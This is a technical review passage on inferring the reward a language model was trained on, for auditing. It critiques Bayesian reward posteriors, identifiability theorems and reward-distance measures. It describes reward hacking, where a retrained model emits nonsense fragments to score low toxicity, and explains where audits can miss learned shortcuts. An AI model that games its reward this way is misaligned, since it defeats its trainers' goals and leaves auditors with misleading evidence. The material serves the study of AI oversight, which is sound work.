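They come closest to discussing misspecification in a short passage on reward over-optimisation, which draws on other researchers' experiments. As a policy moves further from its starting point, its score from the reward model it was trained on diverges from its score from a separate reference reward model, and the growing gap indicates how far the policy is exploiting quirks of its reward. Measuring that gap requires both reward models, whereas reward inference is for auditors who have neither.

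## The view that an audit needs a distribution over rewards

An auditor who receives a single reward function cannot tell how different the other plausible ones are. For example, a report on any one of Joselowitz and colleagues' eight accurate reward functions would have left out the other seven. Bou and colleagues posted *The Alignment Auditor* in October 2025 and later published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They propose that auditors report a posterior distribution over reward functions rather than a single one. If a feature has a positive weight in nearly all the plausible reward functions, the auditor can be fairly confident that the reward favours it.

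The approach comes from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007). Suppose an agent keeps choosing an action that leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of them would explain the choice, so Ramachandran and Amir compute a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one. They start from a *prior*, the distribution before any data, and assume that the agent tries to maximise its reward and follows a fixed policy. They also assume that the more valuable an action is under a given reward function, the more likely the agent is to choose it. They then use Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the observed choices, which gives the *posterior*. When they need a single reward function, they take the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error.

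A posterior also has practical uses. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to choose where another demonstration would most reduce uncertainty, and to train agents that avoid doing badly under the less favourable plausible rewards.

### How The Alignment Auditor works

The reward is again a weighted sum of frozen features, $R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top\phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ averages a language model's hidden states over the output $o$. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and the same variance. As before, $o_i^+$ and $o_i^-$ are the RLHF-trained model's and the base model's outputs in pair $i$, and $d_i = \phi(o_i^+) - \phi(o_i^-)$ is the difference in their features. The Bradley–Terry model gives

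$$P(o_i^+ \succ o_i^- \mid \theta) = \sigma(\alpha\,\theta^\top d_i)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply choices depend on reward. The product of these probabilities and the prior is the posterior, up to a normalizing constant.

No formula gives this posterior exactly, so Bou and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions $q$ for the one closest to the posterior. In their family each weight has its own normal distribution, independent of the others. The search maximises

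$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_i \log\sigma(\alpha\,\theta^\top d_i)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

The first term favours weights that fit the pairs, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior.

They split the pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. After each round they compute the log-determinant of the covariance of $q$, which here is the sum of the weights' log-variances. When it falls, the plausible rewards occupy a smaller volume, which they call posterior contraction and treat as evidence that non-identifiability is shrinking. They write that an expansion "flags potential conflicts or misspecification of the reward".

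They also split the uncertainty of each prediction into two parts. If $y$ is the label that the reward predicts for an output $o$, and $D$ is the data, then

$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid o, D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H[p(y \mid o,\theta)]\big]}_{\text{noise in the data}} + \underbrace{I(\theta; y \mid o, D)}_{\text{ignorance of the reward}}$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable, and one predicts a label with 90% probability and the other with 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each function alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from not knowing which function is right. If both functions predicted 50%, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be noise. More data should reduce the ignorance but not the noise.

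The last stage is to train the base model again with the posterior mean as the reward and compare this run with one that uses the original reward.

### Results

Bou and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The training reward was a toxicity classifier in the main experiments and a reward model for helpfulness in a further test. The table gives the results for the two Llama models. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the inferred reward scores the RLHF-trained model's output higher, and the single-text figures measure how well the inferred reward classifies outputs one at a time.

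| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| Single-text F1 | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| Single-text AUC | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise Brier score | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1285 | −778 | −1184 |

These pairs come from the two models, and the toxicity cut-off comes from a validation set. These choices avoid two of the problems with the maximum-margin experiments. A pairwise accuracy of 75% is hard to judge without the original training reward's accuracy on the same pairs, which would also fall short of 100% because random sampling mislabels some of them.

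The Brier scores are inconsistent with the accuracies. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A reward that ranks a pair wrongly gives the correct order a probability of at most 50%, which adds at least 0.25 to the sum being averaged. If 24.8% of pairs are wrong, the score must be at least 0.062, but the table has 0.053. The other three columns have the same problem, though the discrepancy is tiny for the 8B toxicity run. Bou and colleagues rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration, so the accuracies and Brier scores may come from different predictions. For example, if the RLHF-trained model's output always came first in a pair, rescaling could improve the Brier score just by favouring whichever output came first.

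To test the uncertainty estimates, the team inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to distinguish the resulting outputs from clean ones. The variance of the inferred reward separated them with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the posterior mean. The toxicity classifier's own score, which represents an audit of outputs alone, had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.58.

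Retrained with the reward from round 1, the 1B model learned to hack it. Given a toxic prompt, it produced fragments such as "Edit. And" or "Mcument?)", which contain no insults but make no sense. With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, the sample completions were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original reward.

Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward on frozen features may be too simple for complex behaviour, and that weak features can hide the structure of a task. They also note that they used a classifier in place of human judgement and that their models were small to medium-sized.

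### Why the posterior shrinks whatever the labels are

With this prior and likelihood the posterior cannot expand, so expansion cannot warn of a conflict. The derivation that follows is this report's own and not Bou and colleagues'. Let $v_j^{0}$ be the variance of weight $j$ before a round and $v_j$ its variance afterwards. Setting the derivative of the variational objective with respect to $v_j$ to zero gives

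$$\frac{1}{v_j} = \frac{1}{v_j^{0}} + \alpha^2\sum_i d_{ij}^2\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big], \qquad p_i = \sigma(\alpha\,\theta^\top d_i)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so $v_j$ is never larger than $v_j^{0}$. Reversing a label changes the sign of $d_i$ but leaves $d_{ij}^2$ the same. The labels affect how far the variance falls, because $p_i$ depends on which weights fit them best, but they cannot make it rise. Even if every label had been chosen at random, the log-determinant would still have fallen in every round. A rise would mean only that the optimiser had stopped before reaching the maximum.

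The exact posterior variance cannot exceed the prior variance in any direction, so this is not a side effect of the approximation. The negative log posterior has at least as much curvature as the negative log prior, and the Brascamp–Lieb inequality turns a lower limit on curvature into an upper limit on variance, as an appendix to *Fast Score-Based Sampling via Log-Concave Reductions* (2025) shows. The argument relies on the normal prior, and *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (2024) notes that it does not directly cover a uniform one.

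A case with one feature shows how misleading contraction can be. Let the prior variance be 1 and $\alpha = 1$. In each of 100 pairs, the two outputs differ by one unit of the feature, and in $k$ of the pairs the preferred output has more of it. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature there. The peak is at the $\theta$ that solves $\theta = k - 100\,\sigma(\theta)$, and the variance is $1/(1 + 100\,p(1-p))$ with $p = \sigma(\theta)$.

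| Pairs for and against the feature | Most probable weight | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 3.36 | 0.24 |
| 80 and 20 | 1.31 | 0.06 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 0.04 |

Unanimous pairs leave about six times as much variance as evenly conflicting ones. Under the model, a weight of 3 predicts 95% agreement and a weight of 5 predicts 99%, so the two are hard to tell apart from 100 unanimous pairs, whereas an even split is only likely if the weight is near zero. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves that with enough data, posteriors of this kind approach a normal distribution whose variance is one divided by the product of the sample size and the average curvature. In the logistic model, curvature is greatest where predicted agreement is 50%.

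The inference goes wrong when the split is not noise. Suppose the model prefers the feature in half of its conversations and avoids it in the other half, depending on the setting. These inconsistent preferences make the posterior more certain, and it concentrates on a weight of zero, which describes neither half. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves more generally that when no distribution in the statistical model is the true one, the posterior still concentrates near the available distribution closest to the truth.

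Bou and colleagues' reward is especially exposed to this because it depends only on the output and not on the prompt. A blunt refusal gets the same score whether the user asked for a bomb recipe or a cake recipe. If training favoured refusal in one case and discouraged it in the other, the reward is fitted to opposite labels on the same features. The split of uncertainty would count this disagreement as noise in the data, the part an auditor expects to be harmless.

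Updating in rounds does not help. Suppose the first round has 100 pairs that all favour the feature and the second has 100 that all oppose it. After the first round, the weight is 3.36 with a variance of 0.24. With that result as the prior, the second round moves the weight to −1.38, almost ten standard deviations away. The variance still falls to 0.05, so an auditor who tracked only the log-determinant would report steady progress.

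### What the fall from −196 to −897 means

Bou and colleagues compared a single-round fit with the five-round procedure on the 1B model. The log-determinant was −196 after the single round and −897 after five rounds, but pairwise accuracy was similar, at 0.760 and 0.752. They conclude that the sequential procedure removes ambiguity that cannot be detected from accuracy alone.

If the single round used only a fifth of the pairs, more data of any quality would produce such a fall. If it used all of them, the two procedures should have agreed, because exact Bayesian inference gives the same result whether the data arrive at once or in parts. The difference would then have come from the approximation or the optimiser, which ran for 3,000 steps in each round and so took five times as many steps in the sequential procedure.

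The change is also less dramatic per weight. If the features have the width of the model's hidden state, 2,048 for the 1B model, a fall of 701 in the sum is a fall of 0.34 in the average log variance, so a typical variance shrank by 29%. The larger model's lower log-determinant does not show that its reward is easier to identify, because that model has 4,096 hidden dimensions. Its total of −1285 averages −0.31 per weight, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model.

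The independent normal distributions can also understate uncertainty when features are strongly correlated, as hidden-state features tend to be. Suppose two features always change together, such as the number of words and the number of characters in a text where every word has the same length. The data then determine only the sum of their weights. Take 100 evenly split pairs that differ by one unit of each feature. In the exact posterior, each weight has a variance of about 0.51, because either can grow if the other shrinks. The best approximation by independent distributions gives each a variance of about 0.04. As more pairs arrive, the approximate variance goes to zero, while the difference between the two weights remains exactly as uncertain as it was under the prior. The reported log-determinant can therefore fall without limit even when the data do not determine which of the two features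 the reward favours.

A posterior that tracked correlations would show this ambiguity, so the example supports using a distribution over rewards but counts against measuring its size this way.

### Uncertainty and distance from the data

Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of an output's reward and the output's distance from the training data. They take this correlation and the contraction as evidence that the uncertainty reflects real ambiguity about the reward.

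A linear model produces much of the correlation by construction. If the weights are independent with variances $v_j$, the variance of $\theta^\top\phi(o)$ is $\sum_j v_j\,\phi_j(o)^2$. The team standardised the features, so the average output is at zero and $\sum_j \phi_j(o)^2$ is the squared distance from it. If the weights have similar variances, the reward variance is nearly proportional to that squared distance. This is true even under the prior, before the model is fitted to any pairs. The team's distance measure (Mahalanobis distance) also adjusts for correlations between features, so the correlation with reward variance is not guaranteed, but random labels would produce a similar one.

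The keyword test has the same weakness. Unusual words move an output further from the training data, and the reward variance increases with that distance. The fair baseline is therefore the distance itself, which can be measured without inferring a reward. A toxicity classifier is a poor baseline because it should ignore irrelevant keywords, and its AUC near 0.5 shows that it mostly does.

Detecting an unfamiliar keyword is also different from detecting a shortcut that the model learned. If RLHF had rewarded a particular phrase, the phrase would appear in many of the trained model's outputs. It would then be familiar, and plenty of pairs would determine its weight, so the reward variance would be low. Bou and colleagues expect a reward that has learned a shortcut to be overconfident. To find a shortcut, an auditor would have to look for large weights with small variances and work out what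 they represent.

### Retraining as an independent check

Defenders of the method can fairly reply that its main evidence is the retraining, not the contraction. The retrained model writes new text, its training does not use the posterior variance, and a bad reward can fail visibly, as the round-1 reward did.

Earlier work shows that training a new agent on a learned reward can reveal faults that testing the original agent would miss. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from artificial comparisons while training an agent on those rewards, then froze each reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In a simulated running task, giving the first agent more training between rounds of comparisons improved its performance but made the new agent's worse. Almost all the comparisons were by then between good runs, and McKinney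 and colleagues suspect that this made the reward a poor guide for an untrained agent.

Passing the test is weaker evidence. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward fitted in a simple grid world computed something quite different from the true reward but matched its values on familiar moves. Adding a second goal distorted the fitted reward's values, but an agent trained on it still behaved well. In another variant, with an object that destroyed the goal, the same reward would have sent the agent straight to that object. Training length also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained agents on corrected rewards in three simulated tasks. Results were near-optimal in all three, but performance on the glucose monitoring task deteriorated when training ran for much longer.

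A successful retraining run therefore shows that the inferred reward is enough to produce the measured behaviour from that base model, on those prompts and with that amount of training. As with the maximum-margin rewards, it does not show that the inferred reward matches the original one.

It also does not show that the auditor needed a distribution, because Bou and colleagues trained on the posterior mean, which is a single reward function. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) relays an objection that averaging over a posterior can produce a reward whose best policy contradicts the observed behaviour. This is less of a concern here, because a posterior with a normal prior and a logistic likelihood has only one peak. But for the same reason, the mean should be close to the single best-fitting reward, which ordinary regularised regression would also find.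 Round 1 had a fifth of the data, so the simplest explanation of the hacking is that its reward estimate was worse.

Some evidence suggests that several reward estimates are better than one. In a small two-room task, McKinney and colleagues found that new agents trained on a single reward network sometimes earned almost nothing, while those trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the original agents. A single network gave spuriously high rewards to places missing from the data, and averaging reduced those rewards. A comparable test for language models would subtract a multiple of the reward's standard deviation from its mean during retraining, so that unfamiliar outputs like "Edit. And" lose reward. If that prevented the round-1 hacking, the distribution would have helped in a way that the mean alone could not.

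In a real audit, the original reward is usually unavailable, but the auditor can compare the retrained and audited models on many kinds of prompt. If the inferred reward had averaged out a preference that depends on the setting, the retrained model would show no preference on prompts where the audited model shows one.

### Checks that would expose a conflict

A posterior can be narrow even when the data contradict the prior. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, show that common Bayesian models average the two and that the variance does not reflect the conflict, "giving a false sense of certainty". They propose running the analysis with a set of priors of different strengths. The resulting estimates stay close together when the data agree with the priors and spread apart when the data conflict with them.

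Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, compare the size of an update with the sizes expected under the prior. This suits a sequential audit because the posterior from one round is the prior for the next. An auditor would simulate many second rounds from the first posterior, record how far each one moves that posterior, and see where the real second round falls. In the example where the labels reversed, almost no simulated round would have moved the weight by ten standard deviations. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) recommends checking the model separately from the prior, so that a failure can be traced to one or the other.

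A predictive check tests the model's fit. The auditor draws rewards from the posterior, simulates the labels they would produce, and compares these with the real ones. The check can miss a poor fit if it compares the wrong quantity. Suppose the labels favour a feature in all 50 pairs from medical conversations and oppose it in all 50 pairs from casual ones. A single fit to all 100 pairs correctly predicts that half of the labels favour the feature, so a check of the overall rate finds no problem. Within each type of conversation, however, the fit predicts about 25 out of 50, while the real counts are 50 and 0.

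Fitting each group separately gives weights of about 2.8 and −2.8, each with a variance of 0.27, whereas the pooled fit gives 0 with a variance of 0.04. The separate posteriors are wider, but unlike the pooled one, they describe the model's behaviour. Disagreement between the groups is the sign of conflict that Bou and colleagues hoped to get from expansion. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for reward models. It tests whether a model's confidence in its preferences deteriorates under particular realistic changes to the text, and reports the statistical significance and size of the effect for each scenario. An inferred reward is also a reward model, so the same tests could apply to it.

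These checks can detect conflicts only if the data include comparisons that could reveal them. Bou and colleagues drew one pair of outputs for each prompt, so they could detect conflicts only between different prompts that happened to have similar outputs. To test whether a preference is stable, an auditor would have to present the same choice repeatedly, changing only the wording, the order or the setting.

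## The view that behaviour does not determine the reward

Repeating a choice in many settings gives an auditor better data, but more than one reward function fits even unlimited data. This problem is nearly as old as IRL. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called it degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. Later theorems describe which differences between rewards do not affect behaviour. Some of these differences would reverse an audit's conclusion, though others are harmless.

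### Rewards that make the same behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell assume that the agent behaves optimally and that the observer knows its whole policy and how each action changes the state of the world. The reward depends only on the state, and a discount rate $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent takes action $a_1$ in every state. Let $R$ list the rewards of the states, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

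$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the agent's expected total discounted reward from each state. The condition therefore requires $a_1$ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action does.

Suppose an agent can walk to the kitchen or the hall at each step and always walks to the kitchen. This behaviour is optimal exactly when $R(\text{kitchen}) \ge R(\text{hall})$. Rewards of 5 and 4 satisfy this condition, and so do 1,000 and −1,000. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, because every policy is optimal when the rewards are equal.

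Ng and Russell choose among the candidate rewards by looking for one under which the agent's action beats the next best by as much as possible, with a penalty on large rewards. The maximum-margin method that Joselowitz and colleagues adapted follows the same idea. Preferring a wide margin is a convenient way to break ties, but it doesn't provide evidence that the agent's real reward had a wide margin.

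### What probabilities add

A language model's answers vary, and their probabilities contain information about the size of reward differences as well as their direction. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much of the reward can be recovered, assuming a finite environment, unlimited data and an agent that follows a known formula, such as Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. Under maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. With either formula, the policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change.

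Potential shaping is one way to change the reward without changing the policy. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. When a model writes text, the state is the text so far. The added terms cancel between steps, so if finished text has potential 0, the total reward of every answer changes by $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, the same prompt constant that appears in the log-ratio identity. Shaping can also move reward between the words of an answer. A reward of 1 for a refusal could be given at the last word, or at "I can't" with a later deduction if the answer turns out not to be a refusal. Both produce the same policy, so an auditor could learn that training rewarded refusing but not which words were rewarded.

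The other change redistributes reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average reward the same. Suppose a model can answer from memory or call a search tool that returns a useful result half the time and an error otherwise. The task then ends. If a useful result earns 1 and an error earns 0, calling the tool is worth 0.5 on average. It is still worth 0.5 if these values are swapped. The model would call the tool equally often in both cases, even though an error earns more than a useful result in the second.

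Neither change matters to someone who only wants the best policy for the same environment. But if the tool improves and works 90% of the time, a call has an average reward of 0.9 under the reward for useful results and 0.1 under the reward for errors. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's transition probabilities change, then for any chosen value, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value on average in the new environment. The result requires a reward that depends on what the tool returns, not just on the decision to call it.

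The same framework covers comparisons. If a noisy judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula and compares complete episodes with different starting points, the choices also determine how reward levels compare across those starting points. In RLHF, labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so the training data do not determine how reward levels compare across prompts. The size of the reward gap between two answers can be inferred from how often a noisy judge chooses each one, whereas the choices of a judge who always picks the better answer reveal only the order.

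### What an auditor can recover from a language model

Even if the auditor knows $\beta$ and both models' exact probabilities, and training reached its optimum, the log ratios only let the auditor compare the rewards of responses to the same prompt. The auditor can find, for instance, that a correct diagnosis scores 0.3 above a vague one and that a working program scores 0.3 above a broken one, but not whether the correct diagnosis scores above the working program.

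An auditor who does not know $\beta$ can still rank the answers to each prompt by reward, but may misjudge how strong one preference is relative to another. For example, if developers trained on medical prompts with one value of $\beta$ and on coding prompts with another, an auditor who assumed a single value could be wrong about which preference training had rewarded more strongly.

Stopping early can change the ranking itself. Consider a very simple policy that stores one adjustable score for each answer, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. A small step of gradient ascent on expected reward changes the logit of answer $y$ in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The KL penalty has no effect on the very first step, because the policy still equals the base policy. Here is that step for three answers,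 where $\bar r = 0.52$:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Relative change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | +0.240 |
| B | 49% | 0 | −0.255 |
| C | 1% | 2 | +0.015 |

C has the highest reward, but it is rare and its probability has barely grown. An auditor who read the log ratios at this point would rank A above C. In a real network, the pattern would be less tidy because a change to one answer also affects others. The log ratio would still depend on how often each answer came up in training as well as on its reward.

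If the model never wrote an answer during training, the reward model never scored it, so the answer's log ratio reflects only how the network generalised from other answers. If the base policy gives an answer zero probability, the KL penalty rules it out whatever its reward, so that reward cannot be inferred from behaviour.

An auditor who relies on samples has a similar problem. Suppose training raised the probability of a dangerous answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The log ratio would be 2.3, larger than any in the examples so far, but an auditor who drew 100 samples from the trained model would miss the answer 90% of the time.

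### When the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong

Every method so far assumes a formula for how reward leads to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong the formula can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. They again assume unlimited data, and they judge the inferred reward by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The table shows the errors that each assumption can tolerate.

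| Assumed behaviour | Optimal policies still right | Ranking of all policies still right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No errors | Not recoverable even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any behaviour that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some errors, which have no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

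The temperature and the entropy weight play the same role as $\beta$, so the results agree with the earlier case where an unknown $\beta$ left the ranking intact. Skalse and Abate also show that a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of the environment generally breaks even the weaker guarantee. They found this surprising for the discount rate, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. They suggest that small errors should have small effects, but leave that case to later work.

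Skalse and Abate show that restricting rewards to a simpler class, such as the linear ones in the earlier experiments, leaves the list of tolerable errors essentially the same. A strong enough restriction can remove some of the negative results, though. For example, if only one transition in the environment earns a reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policy is best.

For RLHF, the most likely error of this kind is a wrong base policy. The training objective can be rearranged as

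$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]+\beta H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. An auditor who assumes an ordinary entropy bonus and leaves out the base policy will therefore recover $r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a mixture of the training reward and the habits of the base policy. In the earlier example, training with $\beta=0.1$ moved a model from 90/10 to 80/20, and the true reward difference was −0.08. This auditor would find +0.14 and conclude that training had favoured the answer it actually discouraged. An auditor of a released model whose developer has not published the base policy could make the same mistake.

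### Preferences and errors of reasoning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) covers the case where the auditor has no formula for how a reward produces behaviour. It splits an agent into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the agent's complete, deterministic policy $\pi$ and has to find a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

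Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward, some planner maps that reward to $\pi$. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

Suppose a chat model agrees with users who make false claims. Its reward may favour agreement, which it pursues competently. Its reward may instead favour truth, but confident users reliably mislead it. A stranger possibility is that its reward favours contradicting people and its planner minimises reward. All three explanations can predict the same answer to every possible prompt, so asking the model more questions cannot show which is correct.

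Scientists often choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Any pair that fits the agent must contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, since running the planner on the reward gives $\pi$. No pair can therefore be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. But three useless pairs are hardly more complex than $\pi$:

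- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that has $\pi$ written into it;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises it.

The argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign take little code. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because one could always design a language that gives a favoured planner-reward pair a one-character name. A related result shows that simplicity cannot distinguish even a reasonable explanation of an agent's behaviour from one in which the agent wants the opposite, because reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little complexity.

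A preference for simple explanations can mislead only if the explanation that people would accept is also more complex than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but present this as a conjecture. Their evidence is about humans. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would need to include many such details, and people also disagree about which choices are irrational. It is less clear how much of this applies to a language model.

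The implicit reward resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's second useless pair, because it defines the reward by what the policy does and treats the policy as a perfect optimiser. But an RLHF auditor starts with more information than their observer. Developers know that they wrote code to increase a reward, which makes the reversed sign very implausible. No amount of observed behaviour could replace this evidence about how the model came to behave as it does.

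However, knowing that training increased some reward doesn't show whether a given flaw was part of that reward. Suppose a model makes more arithmetic mistakes after RLHF than before. The log ratios of wrong sums are positive, so an auditor who assumes perfect optimisation will conclude that training rewarded wrong sums. Training may instead have rewarded brief answers, which left the model less room to work through the sums. This problem affects only errors that training made more or less common, because mistakes that the base policy made equally often cancel in the log ratio.

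### Inconsistency depends on what the reward may ignore

Any policy that gives positive probability to the same answers as the base policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. So if the reward can depend freely on the prompt, no behaviour counts as inconsistent.

Suppose an auditor offers a model a choice between A and B in two wordings. The base policy picks A half the time under both. The RLHF-trained model picks A 80% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward that depends on the wording fits these choices perfectly if it puts A ahead by 0.14 under the first and behind by 0.08 under the second. The model's behaviour is optimal under this reward.

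Suppose the auditor decides that the wording should not matter, and fits a reward that cannot depend on it. The difference in reward between the two options must then be the same under both wordings. With equal numbers of choices under each wording, the best fit predicts that the model picks A 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.02. The fitted reward suggests that the model is nearly indifferent, although it has a clear preference under either wording.

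The reward that ignores the wording fits the choices badly, which reveals the inconsistency. Log loss measures prediction error in bits, and a prediction of 50% gives a loss of exactly 1 bit. The average loss per choice is 0.80 bits for the reward that depends on the wording and 0.99 bits for the one that ignores it, which is hardly better than guessing. With 100 choices under each wording, a standard likelihood-ratio test gives a statistic of 53. If the wording made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.8 only about 5% of the time.

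An auditor who reports only the fitted reward loses this information. The rewards used by Joselowitz, Patel and Bou and their colleagues score only the output, so they can't account for anything in the prompt, whether or not anyone considers it irrelevant.

Deciding what the reward may ignore takes judgement. Most people would agree that the order of two options shouldn't matter. But adding "to a child" to a request to explain gravity should change the answer, and a reward that ignored the phrase would make sensible behaviour look inconsistent. Other cases are harder. Someone who mentions being a doctor might reasonably get more detail about drug doses, but probably shouldn't get a different opinion on tax policy.

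Armstrong and Mindermann use *normative* for assumptions about what counts as rational or which rewards are likely, and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Similarly, an auditor can test whether a model's choices depend on a feature, but needs a view about how the model should behave to call that dependence a fault.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If many rewards are equivalent, comparing their raw numbers is misleading. Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which ignores differences of scale, offset and potential shaping. EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form that removes the effect of shaping. If a complete answer counts as a single action that ends the episode, this amounts to subtracting the average reward of the possible answers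 to each prompt. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards, and the distance, as *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) gives it, is

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC is a pseudometric, which means that, unlike an ordinary distance, it can be zero for two functions with different values. This is useful when those functions lead to the same optimal policies.

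*STARC* (2023) introduces standardised reward comparison (STARC), a family of distances similar to EPIC. Each one puts the rewards into a standard form, rescales them to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Unlike EPIC's, the standard form also removes redistribution of reward among the possible results of an action. It therefore follows from Skalse and Abate's theorem on policy orderings that two rewards with a STARC distance of zero rank all policies in the same order.

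Both measures bound *regret*, the reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward function. Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance gives an upper bound on the regret of optimal policies. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in new environments. STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a large distance guarantees that optimising one reward can lead to high regret under the other.

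An inferred reward can be a small distance from the training reward and still have a serious fault. Suppose the training reward gives +1 to half of all answers and −1 to the rest, and the inferred reward is the same except that it gives +2 to one bad answer. With 100 equally weighted answers, the correlation is 0.96 and the EPIC distance is 0.15. With a million, the distance is about 0.0015. In both cases, an unrestricted optimiser of the inferred reward would always choose the bad answer and get the lowest possible training reward. Any valid limit on regret based on this distance must therefore include a factor that grows as the weight on such answers shrinks.

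A KL penalty reduces the damage, but how much depends on $\beta$. Suppose the base policy gives each of the million answers equal probability. For the same distance between the two rewards, an ideal policy trained on the inferred reward would give the bad answer 4% of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and 99.9% of the time with $\beta=0.05$.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) gives a second reason why the choice of test cases matters. It objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values can be inaccurate. In a language model, this could mean scoring a recipe as an answer to a question about tax law. The distance between two rewards would then depend partly on scores for kinds of answers that neither was trained to score.

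The meaning of a reported distance also depends on its scale. Patel and colleagues reported STARC distances from 0.63 to 0.85. If they used the same scale as EPIC, these distances correspond to correlations from 0.21 down to −0.45, so the inferred rewards had little in common with the training reward or even partly opposed it. If they used the plain distance between two vectors of length 1, the correlations are between 0.80 and 0.64.

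### Narrowing the set of rewards

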